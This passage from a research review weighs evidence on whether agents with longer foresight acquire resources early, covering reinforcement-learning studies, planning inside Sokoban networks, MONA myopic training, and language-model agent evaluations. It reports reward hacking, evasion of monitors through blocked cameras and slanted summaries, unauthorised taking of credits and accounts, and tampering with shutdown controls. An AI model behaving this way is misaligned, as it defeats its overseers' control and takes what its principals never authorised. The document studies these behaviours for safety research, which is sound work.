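The researchers varied whether a planner was present, not how far ahead it looked. They also improved the command descriptions and the code that carried out the commands, and used stronger opponents for the combined system. They played only one full game without the planner. They acknowledge that these comparisons don't isolate the planner's contribution, and propose a test that keeps the code and starting conditions the same and only switches the planner on or off. The spending rule is another confound, because some of the patience came from code that prevented JEV from spending the money.

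The controller without a planner also acquired things it never used. It built a Stargate, which produces aircraft, and completed upgrades for air weapons and air armour, but it didn't order a single combat aircraft. Someone looking only for unused acquisitions would have found plenty in the version with less foresight. The version with a planner made some too, such as when it trained High Templar units in one of its wins without ever starting the research for Psionic Storm.

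### Foragers with and without a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) tested whether a world model helps an agent decide when to leave a patch of food. Their agent moves between two patches. The reward for staying in a patch starts at about 30 per step and falls by about 1 per cent with each further step.

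Ecologists use the marginal value theorem to calculate when an agent should leave a patch. The agent should stay until the reward for another step falls to the average reward per step it can get over the whole cycle, including travel. It should leave after about 24 steps when patches are three steps apart, and after about 40 when they are nine steps apart, because travel takes longer.

Fonseca and colleagues compared DreamerV2, an algorithm that learns a world model, with PPO, which learns from trial and error without one. They tested each algorithm 25 times at each of four distances. DreamerV2 tended to stay slightly too long, but its typical stays were close to the theoretical optimum for at least three of the four distances. PPO stayed much too long and, on average, stayed longest at the distance where it should have left soonest. R2D2, another algorithm without a world model, failed to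 learn the task.

DreamerV2 learned its policy from imagined sequences of only 15 steps, which is shorter than the best stay at any of the four distances. It could still time its departures well because it also learned to estimate the value of the situation at the end of each sequence. This supports the earlier point that search depth alone doesn't determine an agent's foresight. But the three algorithms differ in many ways besides the world model, and Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune any of them. Another limitation is that the task tests when to stop gathering, and the agent eats food as it gathers it and can't store any.

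Other evidence suggests that an agent can behave with foresight without an explicit world model. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) describes agents in ForageWorld, a large simulated environment with predators and scattered patches of food that run out. The agents had recurrent neural networks, which can carry information from one step to the next, but no world model or separate memory, yet they showed structured behaviour that resembled planning. Adding or removing a world model may therefore change an agent's foresight less than it appears to.

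### Keys beyond use

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the best-known example of artificial agents that gather more than they can use. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while picking up a key earned nothing. In the training mazes, chests outnumbered keys, so every key was worth having.

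The agents were then placed in mazes with more keys than chests. They kept collecting keys, including keys that had no chest left to open. They acquired a resource before they needed it and often never used it, as the claim about farsighted agents predicts.

Foresight is a poor explanation, however. Langosco and colleagues varied the ratio of keys to chests, but not the agents' lookahead or discounting. In a maze with ten keys and five chests, an agent that planned ahead correctly would stop after five keys, because a sixth would be useless. More likely, training had made collecting keys something close to a goal in itself. One way to check would be to compare each agent's route with those of two scripted agents, one that collects keys as efficiently as possible and one that opens chests as efficiently as possible.

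An agent can also benefit from holding a resource it never uses, if doing so keeps others from using it. *Toy model*, an essay on convergent instrumental goals, describes a hypothetical grid where several robots with different goals push boxes and two weaker agents hold remote controls, one of which can change a robot's goals. According to the essay, a robot would try to take a control that worked only on itself and would then never use it, because it would want only to stop others from using it.

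The essay analyzes this world through reasoning rather than simulation, does not give the robots a planning horizon, and describes its simpler cases as "only mildly supportive" of convergent goals. According to the essay, the tendency should be stronger in richer and more competitive worlds. The example gives a reason to leave rivals out of a direct test at first, since an agent might otherwise fetch the key to keep it from them.

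### Predictors that compete with each other

Agents in a crowd can end up with less when they look further ahead. Rupprecht and Vural (2016), in *Collective Motion of Predictive Swarms*, simulated 5,000 agents moving around a square in which a resource slowly spread out as they consumed it. Some agents moved in whichever direction had more of the resource nearby. Others predicted where the resource would be up to a time τ ahead and headed for places they could reach by then. All the agents moved at the same speed.

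When all 5,000 agents made predictions, they consumed less as τ increased. Each agent's best move depended on everyone else's. Each agent first assumed that the others would simply follow the resource, worked out where some would be left uneaten, and changed course to reach it. But nearby agents all made the same calculation, so they crowded into the places they had expected to be empty. The predicted paths didn't settle when the agents repeated the calculation, and they changed more from one round to the next when τ was larger.

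The problem can arise with only two agents. Suppose one patch holds 10 units of food and another holds 8, and agents that choose the same patch share it equally. If both go to the larger patch, each gets 5. If one of them foresees this and goes to the smaller patch, it gets 8 and the other gets 10. If both foresee it, they both go to the smaller patch, get 4 each, and leave the 10 units in the larger patch uneaten.

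Prediction did help when few agents used it. With τ = 0.1, predictors did better than the rest until about 1,650 of the 5,000 agents were predictors. With τ = 0.03, they kept their advantage until there were about 1,850. When only 1 per cent of the agents were predictors, a longer lookahead always helped within the range that Rupprecht and Vural tested. At 20 per cent, the benefit seemed to end at about τ = 0.05. Adding random movement to break up the crowds made the predictors do worse.

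This experiment varied the agents' lookahead, and it is good evidence that greater foresight doesn't always bring an agent more resources. It doesn't show that farsighted agents want fewer resources or start later, because every agent in the swarm was trying to eat throughout and none could store anything. The result also limits how far we can generalize from the earlier example, in which two agents raced for one resource and the one with the longer lookahead won, since that agent's advantage depended on its rival having a shorter lookahead.

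### Food left uneaten

Sometimes the farsighted choice is to leave a resource where it is. *Modeling Sustainable Resource Management using Active Inference* (Albarracin, Hipolito and colleagues, 2024) simulated an agent whose food grows back when the agent doesn't eat. Active inference is a theory in which agents choose actions they expect to bring their observations closer to the ones they prefer. This agent preferred to be full and had no preference about how much food was left.

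Food and fullness each had three levels. Eating raised fullness and reduced food, and not eating did the reverse. An agent would run out of food if it always ate and starve if it never ate. The agent planned three steps ahead, which should have been enough to predict both outcomes.

Without learning, the agent died, in some runs because it ate too little and in others because it ate until the food was gone. When it could revise its model of how its actions affected food and fullness, it learned to alternate between eating and waiting, leaving food uneaten while it was still somewhat hungry, and survived the full ten steps. In a harsher version, where food grew back half as fast, agents that learned ate less often and again survived the full run, while those that didn't learn lasted about three steps.

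Albarracin and colleagues also reduced the lookahead from three steps to one. Without learning, the agent then died almost immediately. With learning, it took longer to find a strategy, acted more erratically and still didn't survive very long. A longer lookahead therefore helped, but only with a good enough model of the world, much as Jiang and colleagues found. Because the experiment tested only two lookaheads, it can't show how the timing of restraint depends on H.

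The agent left food uneaten as a reserve because the food could grow there, which is consistent with the idea that farsighted agents prepare for later needs. The planner in the fishery waited for the same reason. When a resource grows if left alone, a longer horizon can delay the first harvest, which is the opposite of what the key would lead one to expect. An experimenter who recorded only when the agent took something would therefore wrongly conclude that a farsighted agent had little interest in the resource.

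## Trained systems, and what happens when the horizon is shortened

Experimenters could set how far ahead the battery controllers and search programs in the last section looked, but a neural network that learns by trial and error usually has no such setting. Its designers choose the discount factor, episode length and network size, which influence how far ahead the trained network prepares but don't determine it. Training can also give a network value estimates that substitute for searching further ahead, or habits that look like foresight. Researchers have to study a network's behaviour or look inside it to find out how far ahead it plans, if it plans at all.

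### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from studies using Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8×8 squares.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a "model-free" network, which has no built-in model of how the puzzle responds to moves and no built-in search. The network has three layers of memory cells, laid out like the board, which it updates three times before each move. They counted it as a planner only if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on the result.

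To look for plans, they used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, so the network must have already worked out much of the answer.

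When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes also changed as the network computed. In one level, the arrows first traced a short route that turned out to be impossible, then a longer one that worked. In another, the network changed which target it would push a box to. Several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

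A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so they also tested whether changing the plan changed the behaviour. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and the network normally took the short one. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. When the routes were for the player, the network solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. When they were for a box, it did so in 56 to 81 per cent. With random patterns of similar strength, the success rate was at most 34 per cent on average.

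Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found similar plans in another network of the same design, using difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Their probe predicted more than 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they altered the network's activity to make a box move in a chosen direction, it did so about half the time. In many of the failures, the chosen move would have left the box stuck.

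A plan can reach 50 steps ahead even though the network updates its memory only three times per move, because the network carries the plan over from one move to the next and keeps working on it. Neither the number of layers nor the number of updates gives the value of H, so researchers have to find the network's limits by testing. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network to read larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. The network solved every corridor on boards up to 15×15 squares and failed at 16×16 and above, however much time it had to compute.

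The two teams interpret the planning differently. Bush and colleagues think the network searches in both directions and evaluates what it finds. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and couldn't find one. They also found that how much extra computation a level needed didn't match how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't compare several plans and pick the best, and may instead improve its plan using learned rules of thumb. Such a network might prepare well for needs like those it encountered in training but overlook an unfamiliar one equally far ahead.

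### Extra computation before acting

Experimenters can give such a network more time by showing it the same board for several steps without carrying out its moves. When Bush and colleagues did this for five steps, the network made 15 extra updates, and the plans they read with probes came to match its later moves more closely. They also tested versions of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once they could find well-formed plans in it with the probes.

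In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, six extra steps of computation raised the network's success rate by 4.7 per cent, and the benefit declined slightly beyond 16 steps. In training, the network earned 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing a level, and lost 0.1 for every move. In levels that it solved only with the extra computation, the network without it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early, which earned the reward of 1 but lost the chance to earn 10. The same trained network was less short-sighted when it had more computation, so a network's horizon isn't fixed even after training.

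The network sometimes got extra time on its own by walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowered its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps. In a harder set of levels, the network's plans were less accurate than usual when a cycle began and improved faster than usual during it.

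They tested whether the network was circling to gain time. Forcing it to wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. They also trained new versions with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the network stood still instead of circling, while the combined number of steps it stood still or circled stayed roughly constant.

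Omohundro expected agents to want computing time as a resource, as did Benson-Tilsen and Soares, and here a trained network gives up reward to get it before making moves it can't undo. Circling for six steps loses 0.6 of reward. If we count only the reward of 10 for finishing, this is worthwhile when it raises the chance of success by more than 6 percentage points. The average gain from six extra steps was smaller than that, so circling in every level wouldn't be worthwhile, but it could be in the harder ones. But the network can't save computing time for a later level, and nothing in Sokoban corresponds to a key that it might or might not need.

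### Rewarding one step at a time

Designers can limit how far into the future rewards count during training, though they can't directly set how far ahead the trained network plans. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it throughout the episode, so it can reinforce preparation for a reward that comes much later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes crediting actions over a shorter span to guard against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It focuses on multi-step hacks, in which an early action that looks harmless makes a later one possible.

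MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". It trains the agent to choose the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The sum contains no later rewards. The overseer has to make the estimate without seeing what the action actually led to.

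MONA doesn't necessarily stop an agent from acquiring resources early, because the overseer's foresight can replace the agent's. Suppose we train the agent in the corridor with MONA, using an overseer who scores each step by the value of the position it leads to, at γ = 0.9. An overseer who knows that one door in four is locked gives 0.229 to a first step towards the key and 0.216 to a first step towards the door. The agent learns to fetch the key, even though its training never credits that step with the reward for reaching the target. An overseer who believes that doors are never locked gives 0.282 to the step towards the door, so the agent learns to leave the key.

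Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the agent's next position under the best policy, the agent's policy will be optimal. If the approval equals that position's value under some expert's policy, the agent will do at least as well as the expert.

The MONA paper also proves a result about when an agent has an incentive to control something, meaning that its action can affect that thing and, through it, what the agent is trained to maximise. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas MONA limits this to the next state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. MONA training therefore gives the agent no reason to hold a key at a later step unless the overseer approves of getting it now.

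### The blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, usually of 4×4 cells, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, because the designers want only one box in the hole. But if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both boxes in and earn 2.

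Blocking the camera, like fetching a key, earns no reward itself and is useful only later. Getting the second box is worth taking up to 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts only 50, so an agent whose training covers the whole episode has a reason to block the camera wherever it can.

The experimenters varied the number of steps over which they optimised the agent's behaviour from 1 (MONA) to 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning). They based the approval on a policy that pushes exactly one box into the hole. With accurate approval, the agent optimised over one step did what the designers wanted. As the number of steps increased, agents blocked the camera more often.

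They then added random errors to the approval. With larger errors, the agent needed a longer span to perform well, but even when the errors were large, there were spans at which it performed well and never blocked the camera. With no approval, the agent needed a longer span to learn the task, though it blocked the camera less than it did with very inaccurate approval.

In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the span could be before blocking appeared, as the timing formulas predict. To use this as a safeguard, designers would have to know how many steps the shortest harmful preparation takes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in practice designers won't know this and will have to estimate it cautiously.

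This experiment comes close to the direct test described in the last section, because it varied the horizon and measured whether agents took a preparatory step. It didn't measure when they took it, and the step gave them freedom from oversight rather than a resource they could store. The main version also used exact calculation instead of a neural network. When small networks were used, one trained with MONA still learned the desired behaviour, and one trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera.

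Two further experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks of only two steps. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to repeat one trivial test ten times and then write code that passed it without solving the problem. With MONA, it earned less reward on its own tests but did better on hidden ones.

In the other, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A model that didn't use nationality could average at most 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher by making its summaries sound more favourable for one nationality than for the other. The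 model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its performance. The slanted summary is a simple case of storing information now for use at the next step, and it appeared only when training rewarded both steps together.

### The case against myopic training

The most obvious drawback is lost capability. In a 2016 game of Go, AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have had difficulty producing such a move, because an overseer who couldn't see its point wouldn't have approved it. An agent trained with MONA would similarly pass over a resource whose use only the agent could foresee.

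The MONA paper argues that an agent trained this way can still become better than its overseer, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have made themselves. The paper doesn't recommend MONA for today's systems, where it says designers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. MONA is intended for systems whose plans people can no longer judge, where a brilliant unexplained move would be hard to tell from a harmful one.

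A shorter span doesn't always mean less reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent trained over one step happens to take a path worth 91 in total, while an agent trained over two steps takes one worth −91. The worse path looks better over two steps because its losses come later. Similarly, an agent trained over a short span might stumble on the first part of a long hack by accident, so they can't prove that a short span rules out every long hack. They consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks.

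A second problem is that the approval can reintroduce foresight. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with a simulation. An unchanging copy of the model read the summary, made the decision and received a score, which was then used as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to slant its summaries, this time to influence the copy.

The approval must therefore depend on whether an action looks sensible to the overseer, not on how well it turned out. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways to produce it. One of the safest is for overseers to ask whether the action would help them finish the task themselves. At the other extreme, they could let the agent finish the task and then score the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Consulting better forecasters lies in between. The risk is that traders in a prediction market, for example,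 might notice that a slanted summary will earn a high score and bid up its approval without mentioning the slant.

The same problem would arise with resources. If overseers learned from past results that agents with more money or computing power did better, they might approve of acquiring these resources in general. The agent would then learn to stock up without looking ahead itself. MONA also leaves the agent an incentive to influence the approval, for example by exaggerating how useful a purchase would be.

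The hardest objection to answer is that a system trained over a short span may still have goals that extend beyond it. Language models learn to predict one word or word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training because a system might learn to pursue longer-term aims while it runs. They concede that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning provides. A model with settled tendencies from earlier training might still plan a hack that the reinforcement learning never rewarded. The agents that kept collecting keys after the chests had run out show that a trained tendency can persist after it stops being useful.

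One of their experiments partly answers this. They started with a small network that always blocked the camera and trained it with MONA. The network stopped blocking the camera and learned to push in a single box, in about as many steps as a new network needed. Training over a short span can therefore remove a far-sighted habit as well as avoid creating one. But this network blocked the camera in every episode. If an agent had a long-term goal that it never acted on during training, the same method would have no behavior to correct.

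MONA also offers no protection against harm that takes only one step. An agent that can transfer money with a single command doesn't need a long plan to acquire it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise designers to keep each step smaller than the smallest action that could do unacceptable harm. They argue that hacks within a single step are often easier to detect, but admit that for very capable systems the steps might have to be very short.

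### Resource-seeking in language-model agents

Language models can now operate computers for many steps at a time, and researchers have begun to test whether they take resources without permission. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko gave ten models seven office-like tasks in simulated workspaces with files, logs, written policies and command-line tools. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that normally broke the rules.

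Three of the shortcuts involved taking resources. An agent could move credits from another team's budget without approval, submit a computing job through a privileged account that wasn't its own, or draw on a restricted reserve to make an audit come out right. The others included tampering with controls that would shut down the agent's machine or a training run. Each task had eight versions, which differed in, for example, whether the policy was clear, whether the shortcut was useful, and whether the official procedure worked. With three attempts at each version, there were 1,680 runs.

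The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, so not all of these runs broke a rule. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Most cases came from three of the tasks, including the one about another team's budget.

The comparison between versions shows much more than the overall rate. Each version had 210 runs.

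| Change to the task | Effect on the rate of shortcuts |
|---|---|
| Official procedure doesn't work | +15.7 percentage points |
| Policy permits the shortcut | +6.2 points |
| Policy is vague | +4.8 points |
| Permitted shortcut is no longer useful | −7.6 points |

The bottom row gives the best evidence that the behaviour was instrumental. It compares two versions in which the policy permitted the shortcut, so if the models had taken it only for its own sake, making it useless shouldn't have mattered. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect comparable to that of a broken procedure.

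However, task design explains much of the behaviour. When the official procedure doesn't work, a model has to take the shortcut or leave the task unfinished. In one such case, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and took them from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked version with the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them to report obstacles instead of breaking policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to record that they were stuck. An agent determined to get resources should be harder to redirect than this, although 18 runs is a small sample.

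The models also acquired resources late. They typically tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut only after that had stalled or failed, so these results don't support the claim that agents acquire resources before they need them. Because the shortcut was generally still available after the official procedure failed, even a very farsighted agent would have done best to wait.

Some of the models may have recognised that they were being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 transcripts, though a model could suspect a test without mentioning it. They also list the tasks' short time span as a limitation.

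### Changes during training

A test of a finished model can't show which part of its training produced a tendency. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training. Its developers first trained it on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's answers to problems such as mathematics and coding. At each stage, the model responded to the same 76 written scenarios, and another language model judged whether the responses showed instrumental reasoning.

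The share of responses that did so was 25.0 per cent after the example answers and 38.2 per cent after the preference training. It reached 46.1 per cent at step 200 of the reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent in the final model, so comparing only the first and last figures would miss the rise in between. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5 per cent after the example answers to 22.4 per cent at the end.

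The study is only indirect evidence about resource acquisition. Its six categories of scenario cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception, but none is about gathering resources as such. The study also measures what a model writes about a scenario, not what the model does with tools.

The prompts may have encouraged some of these responses. One asks how the model, as organiser of a climate conference, would handle sceptics, and suggests considering "indirect or subtle approaches". Alparslan and colleagues labelled the scenarios by tone and found that framing explained about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. The scenarios were the same at every stage, so the wording alone can't explain why the rate rose and then fell, though the model's sensitivity to it may have changed.

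They also used a statistical procedure to remove the effect of harmful wording from the scores, and the fall remained. This check may be weaker than it looks, because the procedure left the average score at each of the 16 stages unchanged to three decimal places, which would also happen if it could not change averages.

The judging is also uncertain, since a second judge model agreed with the first on 69 per cent of responses on average but only 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also limited the length of every response. If the later versions reasoned at greater length, the limit could have cut off more of their answers and left less for the judge to detect. The final fall in these scores is probably real, but it could have several causes.

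Alparslan and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics or coding problems gives it little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself. This fits the reasoning behind MONA, since keeping a resource after the problem ends brings no reward. But the model received this kind of reward both while the rate was rising and while it was falling, so the reward's short horizon can't be the whole explanation.

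Neither study of language models varied how far ahead the models planned. Comparing models by the time horizons that the evaluation organisation METR publishes wouldn't make up for this, because those measure the length of the tasks models complete, not how far ahead they plan.

An evaluator could instead keep the model the same and vary when it will need more resources. In the budget task, for example, the evaluator might tell an agent at the start that its credits will probably run out after 5, 20 or 100 more commands, and that the office that grants more could close at any time before then. The longest delay at which the agent still asks for credits at the start would measure its working horizon. A version in which the office never closes would show whether the agent was asking early because of the risk or out of habit.
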